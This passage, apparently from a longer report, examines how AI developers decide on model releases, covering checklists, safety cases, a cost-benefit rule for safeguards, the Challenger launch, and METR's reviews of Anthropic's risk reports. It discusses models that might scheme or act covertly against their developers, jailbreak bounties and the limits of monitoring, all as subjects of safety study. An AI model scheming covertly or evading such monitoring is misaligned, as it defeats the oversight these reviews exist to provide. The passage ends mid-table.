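How the hospitals introduced the checklist probably mattered too. In the 2009 study, local leaders trained the teams, and the share of patients who received all six of the basic safety measures tracked rose from 34% to 57%. Ontario required hospitals to report how often they used a checklist, and they reported using one in nearly every operation. Such reports can be badly wrong. For *Implementing a surgical checklist*, Levy, Senter and colleagues (2012) watched 142 operations on children at a hospital whose records showed that teams always completed the checks due before the first cut. On average, the teams carried out 4 of the 13 checks, and no team did them all.

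A randomized trial suggests that the checklist can benefit patients even in a rich country. In *Effect of the World Health Organization Checklist on Patient Outcomes*, Haugen, Søfteland and colleagues (2015) randomized the order in which surgical departments at two Norwegian hospitals began using the checklist. Complications fell from 19.9% to 11.5% and deaths from 1.6% to 1.0%, though the drop in deaths could have been chance.

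There seems to be no published trial of a checklist for AI evaluators, but the surgical evidence suggests how to write one. Each item should cover something that evaluators already know they should do and that a colleague can verify. For example, evaluators could confirm that the model's tools worked throughout the test, that someone read the transcripts of the failed attempts, and that the tested version is the one the company will release. To avoid the false records that Levy and colleagues found, they could link each answer to a log or transcript instead of ticking a box. Such a checklist could make a low score more trustworthy, but evaluators can't use it to determine whether a middling score means that the model is dangerous.

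### Safety cases and defeaters

A safety case addresses that question of meaning by breaking a claim about safety into smaller claims and attaching evidence to each. Reviewers then look for defeaters, which are reasons to doubt the claims. In the invented case below, the main claim is that releasing a model will not significantly help novices make a known biological weapon.

| Smaller claim | Evidence | Defeater | Response |
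|---|---|---|---|
| The filters block nearly all dangerous requests | Thirty skilled testers found no general way around them in two weeks | They wrote only in English | The team repeats the test in eight languages, then finds and fixes one weakness |
| Every user's requests go through the filters | Logs from the company's own service | A partner that also offers the model has not installed the filters | The company delays release through the partner |
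| Thieves are unlikely to copy the weights | An outside firm tried to break in and failed | The firm did not test what an employee could steal | None yet |

The three claims support the main one because they cover the ways a novice could get help, which are bypassing the filters, finding a service without them or using a stolen copy. If there were a fourth route, the argument would fail even if all three claims were true. A defeater can also weaken the evidence for a claim without showing that the claim is false. For example, filters tested only in English may still work in French, but the tests don't justify saying that they do.

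Because the partner's filters are missing, the company decides to release the model in fewer places. It must also decide how to handle the unanswered question about employees. It can test for theft by insiders, accept the risk openly, or narrow the claim to theft by outsiders. Narrowing the claim fixes the argument but does not reduce the risk. Anthropic made a similar change in May 2025, the same month it switched on its ASL-3 safeguards, when it excluded sophisticated insiders from the attackers its security standard had to stop. It published the change and explained that the few employees able to steal a model did not add much to the overall risk, which allowed readers to disagree.

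### Stating what the decision-maker understands

The executive who approves a release may not have written the safety case or be able to follow all of it. Barrett and colleagues ask that person to write a Personal Understanding Statement. Its main claim is that the executive understands enough to make this particular decision. To support it, the executive has to show that they understand the safety argument, the system and its surroundings, the decision and its consequences, and why they are asking this question rather than another. The last of these matters because an executive might understand perfectly why a model is safe to release with filters but never have asked whether to release it at all.

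For each part, the person says whether they could reconstruct and defend it themselves or are relying on someone else. If they are relying on someone, they must explain why that trust is justified. They also list what they don't understand and say whether the decision depends on it. They can leave a gap that doesn't affect the decision, but otherwise they must fill it, find someone they have good reason to trust, or not decide.

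An executive approving Anthropic's June judgment on Mythos 5, for example, might have been able to explain why the model's poor strategic judgment counted against it. The executive might also have trusted the biologists' ratings because several biologists independently reached similar views, but had no idea how the RNA experiment produced its scores. That would matter little if the conclusion did not depend on the scores.

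In the trial, a team of four applied the method to a fictional company, RobotCorp, whose robots work alongside people. Its chief executive wanted to use Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 throughout the company. The team began with a real safety case in which Google DeepMind argued that its model was not capable enough of scheming, or secretly working against its users, to cause severe harm. That case assumed Google's internal oversight, which a customer doesn't get. It also addressed severe harm, which Barrett and colleagues took to mean more than $1 billion, while RobotCorp wanted to keep losses below $10 million.

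Because the team could not answer some of the defeaters it found, it first limited the plan to a coding assistant for product developers and added controls. It then narrowed the decision from whether to deploy the assistant to whether to keep investing in controls and evidence. The 18 defeaters it listed include the possibility that an AI agent could act faster than its overseers can respond, and the fact that nobody had derived the case's main safety target of 1 in 10,000. The team also compared the case with official guidance on human insider threats and found that it had missed the danger that the assistant might influence employees or help a malicious one.

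The second scenario was the argument of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares about superintelligent AI. The team only sketched how to apply the method to it. They found that the same structure could represent the argument, but that the argument relied much more on theory and indirect evidence than on measurements of a particular system.

The trial did not test the most important part, whether a decision-maker understands the case. The team devised exercises to check this, such as defending the case without AI help or finding the flaw in a plausible AI-written answer, but nobody took them. No real executive was involved, the team had no evidence yet for its new controls, and no second group worked on the same problem without the method. The method's developer also supported the team. Nobody knows whether writing such a statement would lead an executive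 to a better decision. Barrett and colleagues also leave open how a chief executive can justify trusting a technology chief who trusts a head of research who trusts the engineers.

### How a polished argument can hide awkward facts

People usually write a safety case to support something they already want to do, so they look for evidence that fits. Each round of editing then removes detail about conflicting evidence. A page on testing might record that two of nine experts thought a model was over the threshold. The summary might mention "some variation in expert views", and the version that reaches the chief executive might say only that experts judged the model to be below the threshold, which is true of most of them but leaves out the two who disagreed.

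In 2006 a Royal Air Force Nimrod caught fire over Afghanistan, and all 14 people aboard died. The plane had a safety case. *The Nimrod Review* (2009), Charles Haddon-Cave's official inquiry, found that the people who prepared it had assumed the Nimrod was safe anyway because it had flown for 30 years. The contractor had left about 40% of the hazards open and another 30% unclassified when it presented the work as finished. The safety case missed the danger that destroyed the plane and gave people a reason to stop looking for dangers.

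To find such problems, Barrett and colleagues suggest asking whether someone has left out awkward facts or played down the views of experts who disagree. They also suggest checking whether the conclusion reflects doubts acknowledged elsewhere in the case, and whether the argument holds only because its writers defined the system narrowly. These questions are more pressing now that a model can produce a fluent safety case that nobody has thought through. If the model under assessment helped write the case, reviewers also have to ask whether they can trust the text at all.

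One partial remedy is to show the chief executive the most unfavorable evidence unedited. The summary could begin with the unanswered defeaters and the dissenting experts' own words, and someone who did not write the safety case could choose what to include. The RobotCorp team looked for this problem in its own case and recorded that it had found none, but that result is hard to interpret because the team was checking its own work.

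### Which tools have changed decisions

The evidence for a change in what AI companies do is strongest for thresholds. OpenAI tightened its controls on Astra as soon as it could not rule out Critical cyber ability. Anthropic built and switched on filters that, according to Karnofsky, who works there, would otherwise have been weaker. Both companies might have taken some precautions anyway, but their actions were visible and their policies had called for them in advance.

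Surgical checklists have changed how operating-room teams work, at least where hospitals trained people to use them, and there is fair evidence that patients benefited. Nobody has shown similar effects on release judgments. Safety cases changed the decision at RobotCorp, a fictional company, while the Nimrod's safety case documented a decision already made. So far, the Personal Understanding Statement has only recorded understanding. Anthropic's Risk Reports also mostly document decisions, although the officer who approves launches relies on their assessments.

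A company could test whether its checklists and safety cases change its decisions. The people responsible for a release would write down what they expect to recommend, and how sure they are, both before and after they open the checklist or read the safety case. If no safety case has led to a delay, an extra test or a narrower launch after 20 releases, the company is probably using safety cases to record decisions it makes in some other way.

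## Choosing an action when the tests cannot settle the question

A release team can run every test it has time for, answer every defeater it finds and still not know whether a model is above a threshold. The team then has to estimate how likely the model is to be dangerous and, separately, decide what the company should do at that probability. Test results help with the estimate, but the decision also depends on how much harm the model could do, how well the safeguards work and what they cost.

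People easily confuse a decision to apply safeguards with a claim about what a model can do. In February 2026 OpenAI released a coding model, GPT-5.3-Codex, with the safeguards it reserves for High cyber ability. OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) explains that the company had no definitive evidence that the model had reached High, but treated it as High because it could not rule this out. According to Fortune (2026), however, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called it "our first model that hits 'high' for cybersecurity", and anyone who read only his post would have thought the tests had settled the question.

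### A rule for adding safeguards

A simple rule connects the probability to the action. A company should add safeguards when

p × r × L > c.

Here p is the probability that the model is above the threshold, and L is the expected harm if it is above and has no added safeguards. L is an average because even a dangerous model may never reach a capable attacker. The safeguards would prevent a share r of that harm, and c is the total loss from using them, including extra computing and the legitimate work they block. The left side is the expected harm the safeguards would prevent. The rule assumes that a model below the threshold does no serious harm, so safeguards on it would bring losses and no benefit.

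Suppose a company thinks there is a 10% chance that its model is above the threshold, and expects $2 billion of harm if it is. Filters costing $50 million would prevent 80% of that harm. The first row of the table shows the result, and the other rows change p or L.

| Invented case | p | L | r | Harm prevented | c | Add safeguards? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 10% | $2 billion | 80% | $160 million | $50 million | Yes |
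| Lower probability | 2% | $2 billion | 80% | $32 million | $50 million | No |
| Lower probability, greater harm | 2% | $20 billion | 80% | $320 million | $50 million | Yes |
| Less harm | 10% | $500 million | 80% | $40 million | $50 million | No |

Adding the filters is the better choice when p is above c ÷ (r × L), which is about 3% with the starting values. This break-even figure is often more useful than a precise estimate of p. If five evaluators' estimates of p range from 5% to 40%, they should all add the filters, and they don't need to spend time resolving their disagreement.

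The rule is less useful for catastrophes, because nobody knows L to within a factor of ten or perhaps a hundred, so the break-even probability is just as uncertain. It also treats a 1% chance of losing $100 billion as no worse than a certain loss of $1 billion. Most people would pay extra to avoid a disaster that society might not recover from, so the rule understates the case for safeguards against the worst harms. Applying it also requires measuring deaths and lost sales in the same unit, which is uncomfortable, but a company that releases a model without doing so is still trading one against the other.

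A company can also get the wrong answer by leaving out other people's losses. It bears most of c itself, but people outside the company would suffer most of L. If it counts only the harm it might have to pay for, it sets L too low, and the rule can favor release when it shouldn't.

### When another test is worth the wait

We can use the same numbers to work out when a company should delay a release to run another test. At the starting point, releasing now with filters has an expected cost of $90 million, made up of $50 million for the filters and $40 million of harm that gets past them. Releasing without filters has an expected cost of $200 million.

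Suppose a new test would flag 90% of models above the threshold and 20% of those below it. If the test flags the model, the probability that the model is above the threshold rises from 10% to 33%, and the company adds the filters. If the model passes, the probability drops to 1.4%, which is below the break-even point, so the company releases the model without the filters.

| Invented choice | Expected cost of filters | Expected remaining harm | Total |
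|---|---|---|---|
| Release now without filters | $0 | $200 million | $200 million |
| Release now with filters | $50 million | $40 million | $90 million |
| Wait for the new test, then choose | $13.5 million | $56 million | $69.5 million plus the delay |
| Wait for a weaker test, then choose | $50 million | $40 million | $90 million plus the delay |

The new test saves $20.5 million. If each week of delay costs $5 million in lost sales and lost benefits to users, the test is worth a wait of four weeks but not five. All of the saving comes from filters the company no longer has to run. Expected harm rises from $40 million to $56 million because the test misses some dangerous models, so a test can be worth running by this rule and still leave the public slightly less safe.

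The weaker test flags only 70% of the models above the threshold. A flag would raise the probability to 28% and a pass would lower it to 4%. Either result would tell the evaluators a good deal, but both probabilities are above the break-even point, so the company would add the filters either way. The test is therefore not worth even a day's delay for this decision.

Often the best choice is to release with safeguards and keep testing. If the $50 million pays for a year of filters, running them during a test costs about $1 million a week, much less than holding the model back. Delay makes more sense when the safeguards are weak or when the company cannot undo the release, for example if it publishes the weights.

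Running another test also makes sense when it is quick and the result could prevent serious harm. In February 2026, before letting staff use an early version of Mythos Preview widely, Anthropic set aside 24 hours to check whether the model might damage the company's own systems. It had never done this before, and a bad result would have kept the model out of those systems.

According to Anthropic's system cards, once the company has safeguards strong enough to keep the risk low, it may analyze in less detail whether a model has crossed a threshold, because the answer matters less to its overall assessment. This is sensible for a single launch. But the answer might still matter to a government deciding whether to regulate, or to the staff planning safeguards for the next model, so a test may be worth running even if it has no value for the launch decision.

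### Precaution when safeguards are ready

Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 under its stricter ASL-3 safeguards without having determined that the model needed them. Its staff had judged that the previous model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, did not need the safeguards, but had warned that its successors might. Anthropic explained that adopting the safeguards early let it practice with them before it depended on them, and that it could remove or adjust them if further tests showed that Opus 4 did not need them.

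The safeguards included classifiers, separate AI systems that screen requests and answers and block a narrow range of information about weapons. Anthropic also offered rewards to outsiders who found ways around them. To protect the weights, it used more than 100 security controls, one of which limits how fast data can leave the systems that hold them. The weights are so large that copying them through a slow connection would take a long time, giving staff more chance to notice a theft. The classifiers added moderate computing costs and sometimes blocked harmless questions. In the rule's terms, c was low and mostly reversible, so even a modest p was enough.

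OpenAI made a similar choice two months later with ChatGPT agent, which can browse the web and carry out tasks for a user. The company treated it as High in biology and chemistry without definitive evidence that it could meaningfully help a novice cause severe harm. An OpenAI employee quoted by Fortune (2025) said releasing it without such protections would have been "deeply irresponsible" even though nobody could be sure it was dangerous. In August, OpenAI gave the reasoning version of GPT-5 the same label for the same reason.

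*Risky Business*, from NTI, a nonprofit that works on nuclear and biological threats, praised the early classification of ChatGPT agent as High and called it an example for other developers. *ChatGPT Agent*, a post on LessWrong, was more skeptical, pointing out that OpenAI had not clearly said whether it had put in place the security controls that a High model requires, and that outsiders could hardly check such a claim anyway. This doubt matters because a cautious label prevents harm only if working safeguards come with it.

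Google's framework sets an alert threshold below each critical level as a precaution. Google's *Gemini 2.5 Deep Think Model Card* (2025) reports that the model reached the alert threshold for helping people with few resources cause mass casualties. Google needed further study to determine whether the model had also reached the critical level. It released the model with filters, monitoring and a policy of closing abusive accounts. These extra precautions were mainly against misuse because Google's security already met the standard for the critical level. Google argued in an internal safety case that the measures dealt with the risks it had found, and its internal Responsibility and Safety Council made the release decision.

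The GPT-5.3-Codex decision is the easiest to follow from scores to action. OpenAI had studied past cyberattacks that did severe harm and found that each required finding advanced flaws, carrying out an attack from start to finish, and working consistently. It matched each skill to a test. GPT-5.3-Codex was the first model to pass all three tests, while GPT-5.2-Codex had not been consistent enough. On the test OpenAI linked to consistency, GPT-5.3-Codex scored 90% against its predecessor's 87%, so a small improvement may have been enough to change how the company treated it.

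OpenAI considers passing the tests necessary but not sufficient for High, because none of them involves a well-defended target with people watching for intruders. By contrast, the test results for a later biology model, GPT-Rosalind-5.5, did meet the threshold for High. ChatGPT agent had received the same label on much weaker evidence, which is another reason not to read the label as a measurement.

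These companies all took precautions because they could not rule out a danger, but they also all released their models. The precautions were filters and controls that they had already built or were about to finish. The cases are good evidence that a developer will accept the burden of extra safeguards when it is unsure whether a model is dangerous, but they tell us very little about whether it would give up a launch for the same reason.

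### When the only precaution is to hold the model back

Suppose the company in the invented example has no working filters and can prevent the harm only by not releasing the model. Holding it back would prevent nearly all of the harm from public use, so r is close to 1, but it would cost perhaps $3 billion in lost sales and lost benefits. If L is $2 billion, holding the model back would not be justified at any probability. If L is $20 billion, the company should hold it back once p exceeds 15%. With the same L and filters that cost $50 million and prevent 80% of the harm, the break-even probability would be about 0.3%.

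A company can reasonably add filters on a slight suspicion and ask for much stronger evidence before withholding a model. But this means that when withholding the model is the only protection left, being unable to rule out danger is no longer enough reason to do it. A company facing a $3 billion loss also has a strong motive to find that the probability that the model is dangerous is 10% rather than 20%. One defense is to have evaluators record their estimate of that probability before anyone tells them what each action would cost.

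*How to Say No to the Next AI Release* (Newman, Raman and colleagues, 2025) argues that safeguards are often too weak to be the only line of defense, so companies' plans must include the option of not releasing a model. It calls for thresholds with a margin of safety, set with help from governments, universities and civil society. The margin would make up for some of the uncertainty in p. Outside involvement addresses the problem that the company loses sales if it withholds a model, while the public would suffer the harm if it releases one.

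Anthropic came closest to withholding a model in April 2026, when it gave Claude Mythos Preview only to selected partners for defensive work. But the evidence in that case was not very ambiguous, because the model could find previously unknown flaws in major operating systems and web browsers and build attacks on them without help. In *Claude Mythos*, Mowshowitz contrasts this with OpenAI's decision in 2019 to delay GPT-2, an early language model that turned out to be harmless. OpenAI worried in general about what cheap machine-written text might do, while Anthropic could point to working attacks. Anthropic lacked a safeguard good enough for a public release. In the rule's terms, p was close to 1 and r was uncertain.

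Anthropic says in a footnote to the system card that its decision to limit access did not stem from its safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy. It judged that the risk from new chemical or biological weapons would have stayed low even after a general release. One of the strictest release decisions by a leading developer therefore came from judgment outside the framework. Readers who trust Anthropic may find that reassuring, but it also means that the framework would have allowed a general release that the company thought unwise.

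Limiting access preserved more of the model's benefits than withholding it completely, because the people with the most to gain from it could still use it. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that about 50 initial partners found more than 10,000 serious security flaws in roughly two months, after which the company added about 150 organizations. The number of flaws repaired may be much lower. Simon Willison, an independent software developer, thought the restriction sounded necessary, and his *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing* (2026) cites the company's argument that the software industry needed time to prepare.

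OpenAI's response to Astra is a better example of a disruptive precaution taken because of uncertainty alone. OpenAI paused some internal work before it knew whether the model had Critical cyber ability. By the time it released the model, it had strengthened its protections and determined whether the model had that ability. Nobody outside the company knows how long it would have delayed the release otherwise.

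### One model in two forms

According to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026), Anthropic said when it announced Mythos Preview that wider access would depend on whether it could build sufficient safeguards. On June 9 it decided that its safeguards were sufficient. It released Fable 5 to the public with new classifiers and gave vetted partners Mythos 5 with some of those classifiers turned off.

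Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) gives the evidence that the classifiers worked. Outsiders were offered rewards for finding a universal jailbreak, a method that makes a model behave as if it had no safeguards, and found none in more than 1,000 hours. An outside partner sent harmful cyber requests, some disguised with 30 known tricks, and the model complied with none. However, the UK's AI Security Institute made progress toward a universal jailbreak in a short initial test. Anthropic thinks preventing such jailbreaks completely is probably impossible, and aims to make them slow and costly enough that it can catch them first.

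Anthropic chose to release Fable 5 with filters that block too much rather than wait for more precise ones. When a classifier detects a risky topic, an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers instead. This happened in fewer than 5% of sessions on average, but it affected some users much more than others. Fable 5 initially handed over most questions about biology and chemistry, so a novelist would never notice the filters, but a biologist might hardly get to use the model at work.

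Those restrictions applied even though Anthropic had judged the model to be below CB-2, its threshold for new weapons. The two decisions are consistent because a verdict of "below" may mean a probability of 2% or of 40%, and either can justify a filter if the harm is great enough. Applying the rule requires the probability, which a yes-or-no verdict leaves out.

Releasing one version with filters and one without lets the company make a different choice for each group of users. Suppose filters would prevent $100 million of expected harm among the general public at a cost of $50 million. Among vetted defenders, they might prevent only $1 million of expected harm and cost $20 million, because they would block the work the defenders need the model for. A single policy would therefore be wrong for one of the groups. This approach depends on good vetting, though, and it doesn't protect against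 theft, since anyone who copied the weights would have the model without its filters. Anthropic thought a sophisticated state attacker that made a determined attempt could have a significant chance of accessing the unprotected biology abilities.

*Behold Mythos!*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, called the split reasonable while security teams continued their work, although it noted that some observers saw the emphasis on danger as marketing. It objected to another Fable 5 classifier, which limits help with building frontier AI models. Anthropic says it wants to avoid speeding up developers who have weaker safeguards. But the restriction also hampers Anthropic's competitors and may benefit the company overall, so its decision to impose the restriction is weak evidence of how serious the risk is.

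The arrangement lasted three days before a US government order suspended access to both versions. Anthropic kept the approach for later models. According to its *Claude Mythos 5.2* page, it also limited Mythos 5.1 to a small set of vetted organizations.

### If rivals' models already pose the danger

Marginal risk is the danger a release adds to what already exists. In the invented example, L was $2 billion because attackers had nothing else as good. Suppose 90% of that harm would happen anyway, because a rival offers an equally capable model without filters. The release then adds only $200 million of expected harm if the model is above the threshold. Filters would prevent $16 million of harm and still cost $50 million, so under the rule, the developer should now leave them off, even though the model and its test results are the same.

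The arithmetic is sound, and ignoring it has drawbacks. If attackers switch to the rival, the filters prevent little and still block some of honest users' work. A careful developer that withholds its model may also lose customers and influence to a less careful one.

But every company can make this argument about the others. Suppose three companies have equally dangerous models and no filters. Each is right that its own filters would achieve almost nothing while the other two models are available, so each sensibly declines to add them. Yet if all three added filters, they would together prevent $160 million of harm at a total cost of $150 million. In the Mythos Preview system card, Anthropic called it "alarming" that the world seemed headed for superhuman systems without stronger safety mechanisms across the industry, and marginal reasoning is one way that could happen.

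The standard of comparison also drifts if evaluators compare each new model with the best one available. If each is 10% more dangerous than the last, every release looks like a minor addition, yet after 25 of them the danger has grown almost elevenfold. A fixed baseline prevents this. Google compares Deep Think with a world without generative AI, and Anthropic designed the Opus 4 safeguards to stop help beyond what was possible without large language models. Under either baseline, a company can't justify a release by pointing to a rival's model. But it may add safeguards that prevent nothing, because the harm will happen through another model.

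A company also seldom knows enough about its rivals to make the comparison. It would need to know how capable their models are in an attacker's hands and how well their filters work, and it has an interest in believing that the models are dangerous and the filters weak. The comparison can also leave out part of the risk. For Mythos 5, Anthropic judged that state attackers were no more likely to gain access to the model's unprotected abilities than to those of other models on the market. That judgment covers only the chance of theft, so a thief could still gain more from Mythos 5 than from the other models, and Anthropic rated the risk of new weapons higher for this model than for any it had made before.

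Releasing a model can also make rivals' models more capable. Other developers can copy a released model's abilities by training on its answers, a technique called distillation, and Anthropic says it has caught large-scale attempts to do this. A company that cites a rival's model as a reason to release its next one may therefore have helped create that rival model through an earlier release.

Expecting rivals to catch up can be a reason to restrict a model's release. Part of the case for limiting the release of Mythos Preview was that others would soon build similar models, so defenders needed a head start.

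A release team can check whether this argument changes the decision by applying the rule twice, once with a fixed baseline and once with rivals' current models as the baseline. If both calculations lead to the same action, the team doesn't need to resolve the dispute. If they differ, as they do in the invented example, the decision depends on claims about competitors, and the team should tell whoever approves it. At Anthropic, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer usually decide, but the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must also approve the Risk Report if this argument plays a major role.

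## Release pressure and outside review

A decision rule is only as good as the estimates people put into it, and an approaching launch date can shift those estimates even when nobody lies or wants a bad outcome. A tight schedule leaves time for fewer tests, which makes release more likely if the company releases models unless someone shows they are dangerous, but prolongs the wait if it holds them back until someone shows they are safe. A rival's launch makes delay more expensive, which is a legitimate reason to reconsider the decision but not evidence that the model is safer. People who have worked with the same colleagues for months may also hesitate to object alone.

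### The night before the Challenger launch

The best-documented case of such pressure is the launch of the space shuttle Challenger on January 28, 1986. The shuttle broke apart 73 seconds after liftoff, and all seven people aboard died. Hot gas had escaped through a joint in one of its two booster rockets. A pair of rubber O-rings sealed each joint, and cold rubber is slower to spring back and close a gap.

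The night before the space shuttle Challenger launched, engineers at Morton Thiokol, the company that made the boosters, advised NASA not to launch because the forecast was for freezing weather and no shuttle had flown with O-rings colder than 53°F. On that 53°F flight, more soot had leaked past the rings than on any other. But the evidence was mixed, because soot had also leaked past a ring at 75°F. NASA asked Roger Boisjoly, one of the engineers, to quantify his concern. He later told the presidential commission investigating the accident that he couldn't, but that he knew the cold was "away from goodness".

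NASA managers attacked the advice, and one asked whether Thiokol wanted him to wait until April. Thiokol's managers left the call and talked among themselves for about half an hour. A senior executive told Robert Lund, the head of engineering, to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat. Four managers, including Lund, then approved the launch over the engineers' objections. The commission found that the NASA officials who made the final decision never heard about the dispute.

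Ordinarily, a contractor had to show that its equipment was ready to fly. That night the engineers came to feel they had to prove the boosters would fail, and Lund testified that they could not. Nobody could have proved the launch was safe either, so the outcome depended on which side had to prove its case.

The engineers already had records that would have made a stronger case. They had focused on flights with damaged O-rings, which had taken place in both warm and cool weather. The commission also included the flights without damage.

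| O-ring temperature | Flights | Flights with O-ring damage |
|---|---|---|
| 63°F or below | 4 | 4 |
| 66°F or above | 20 | 3 |

If temperature made no difference, there would be only about a 1 in 300 chance that the four coldest flights would all be among the seven damaged ones. The commission had months to find this pattern and knew where to look, while the engineers had a few hours. Still, a release team that studies only its alarming test results could miss a similar pattern.

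### How the damage came to seem normal

In *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), the sociologist Diane Vaughan describes what she calls the normalization of deviance, in which people gradually come to accept a departure from what they originally expected because nothing terrible has followed. She studied the decision for years and rejected the popular explanation that managers had knowingly risked lives to keep to a schedule.

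The boosters' designers had not expected hot gas to damage the O-rings at all. After the second shuttle flight, in 1981, engineers found that gas had eroded one. They calculated that a ring could lose considerably more rubber and still seal, and approved further flights. When worse damage appeared, they compared it with the damage they had already accepted instead of with the original design. They went through the required reviews each time, so nobody had to break a rule. The physicist Richard Feynman, who served on the commission, rejected this reasoning. Because the rings were not supposed to erode, he saw any erosion as a sign that something was wrong and did not accept the amount of remaining rubber as a measure of safety.

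Vaughan thinks the same culture shaped the final call. NASA expected engineers to support their advice with numbers, and the engineers accepted that standard. Boisjoly's worry was correct, but it was a weak argument by that standard.

Charles Perrow, another sociologist, objected in the 1999 edition of his book *Normal Accidents* that Vaughan had used culture to explain what was really an exercise of power. In his view, managers overruled engineers and could do so because they were in charge. Some of the record supports him. Boisjoly had warned his superiors in writing six months earlier that a failed joint could kill a crew, so he had not come to see the damage as normal. Vaughan's account explains the years of approvals better than it explains the final half hour, when managers overruled the engineers.

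The two explanations suggest different remedies. If people have slowly lowered their standards, someone should regularly compare the current evidence with the original standard. If managers are overruling experts who still see the danger, the experts need a way to take their objection to whoever makes the final decision.

### Signs of pressure at AI companies

In April 2025 the *Financial Times* reported that OpenAI had given staff and outside testers only days to assess its latest models, compared with several months for some earlier ones. A person who had tested GPT-4 told the newspaper that testers had discovered some of its dangerous abilities only two months into testing. OpenAI replied that automation had made its testing more efficient and that it was confident in its checks for catastrophic risks.

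METR made a similar complaint under its own name after testing OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini before their release that month. TechCrunch's *OpenAI partner says it had relatively little time to test* reports that METR had less time than for earlier models and thought more effort would have produced higher scores. OpenAI denied compromising safety. METR also said that testing a model's abilities before release is not enough by itself to manage the risk.

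These reports are good evidence that testing periods shrank, but they do not show that a longer test would have changed either release decision. Automation may have made up for some of the lost time, though automated tests mostly find problems someone has already thought to look for, so they are a poor substitute for two months of exploration.

A lack of hard tasks can limit an evaluation more than a lack of time. METR (2026) could not find the upper limit of Mythos 5's abilities with the tasks it had, and an extra week with them would not have solved the problem.

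Karnofsky, who defends Anthropic's policy, said that the prospect of a pause was distorting the company's risk assessments. This is the most direct statement about pressure on a judgment. Dropping the promise to pause removed that source of pressure but also a protection.

Money may also add to the pressure to release. *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) reports that investors valued Anthropic at $965 billion in May and that the company was racing OpenAI to go public. This gives both companies a motive to avoid long delays, but there seems to be no public evidence that it changed a particular release judgment. There is also evidence of restraint, as both companies reported slowing some of their reinforcement learning to improve safety (Cotra, 2026, *Evidence about risk should be transparent*).

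It is harder to judge whether AI companies have normalized deviance. When Anthropic's models began to pass its automated research tasks, the company openly switched to other evidence and kept concluding that the models were below the threshold. This resembles the O-ring approvals in one way, since a result that would once have caused alarm became routine. But the tasks were much easier than a researcher's job, so passing them did not mean anything had gone wrong. The resemblance would be closer if the company relaxed its new standard as soon as a model met it.

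### How a reviewer can accept a conclusion and reject the argument

An outside reviewer is not under pressure to launch the model and may notice when a standard has slipped. In its August 2026 Risk Report, Anthropic judged that its models posed a low risk of causing a catastrophe through misalignment, which means pursuing aims their developer did not intend. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed that judgment for METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*.

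Their best guess was that Anthropic was right about the risk as of July. But they based this mainly on the models' limited capabilities, and less on the safeguards or the training meant to align the models. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment".

These positions are compatible because the risk depends on several things going wrong together. Anthropic argued, among other claims, that its models probably lacked strong abilities to act covertly, that severe hidden misalignment was very unlikely, and that safeguards would probably limit the harm. A reviewer who accepts only the first claim may still conclude that the risk is low. In the invented example below, each probability assumes that the conditions above it hold, so multiplying them gives the risk.

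| Invented estimate | Company | Reviewer |
|---|---|---|
| The model has dangerous hidden aims | 2% | 30% |
| It is able to cause a catastrophe covertly | 2% | 2% |
| Safeguards fail to stop it | 20% | 60% |
| Overall risk | 0.008% | 0.36% |
| Overall risk if a later model's covert ability rises to 50% | 0.2% | 9% |

The company and the reviewer both put the current risk below 1%. Their estimates differ by a factor of 45, but this has little effect on the decision until a more capable model arrives. The company then still estimates a small risk, while the reviewer estimates one that most people would find intolerable. A release team that recorded only "METR agreed that the risk was low" would therefore omit the part of the review that matters most for its next model.

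Jurkovic and colleagues were also not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. If the company would probably have reached the same conclusion about a more dangerous model, its conclusion is weak evidence that this one is safe. Examples left out of the public report made the reviewers think Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

METR's reviewers relied only on Anthropic's internal version of the report and described their work as "relatively lightweight". Anthropic could have vetoed publication or removed any passage, but did neither. METR made minor changes after receiving the company's comments, but said it had changed none of its conclusions.

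In other reviews, METR has judged a conclusion separately from the support given for it. METR (2026) found in May that Anthropic's February report did not adequately support its conclusion about the risk from automated research. METR then updated its review to cover changes it expected Anthropic to make to the report. In November, METR agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models had been low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. An early warning threshold should trip while the risk is still low, so this doubt matters even though METR accepted the overall assessment.

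Cotra cautions against describing outside review as verification. Companies do not yet make structured claims about risk that an outsider can clearly confirm or refute, and researchers have not settled on a way to measure whether a model would try to undermine human control. An outside reviewer's conclusion is still a judgment, though one made under different pressures from the company's.

METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it works from a research center that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues that an accountant with comparable ties would often have to withdraw from an audit. He also objects that METR has too few staff and that Anthropic can revoke any authority it gives METR. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* says that METR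 takes no payment for its risk assessments, though companies give it access and free use of their models. METR has bluntly criticized Anthropic, which is evidence that social ties did not keep it from speaking up. The reviews don't show whether closer ties made METR more willing to accept that the risk was low.

### Assessors inside the companies

In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised to give outside evaluators ongoing access similar to an employee's, and compared them to the supervisors who work inside banks. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, made a similar promise. Anthropic announced its terms with METR on October 15. Akinai Kanehiro (2026), writing in Japanese for the news site Nihon Jiji Shimbun, reports that six METR staff received company hardware, desks and nearly the same access as Anthropic's risk assessment team.

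OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* followed on November 16 and named Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. Two of these groups have published detailed terms, Apollo Research in *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) and Transluce in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*.

| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
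| Team | Six people | Six people for four months | Staff approved by OpenAI, for six weeks |
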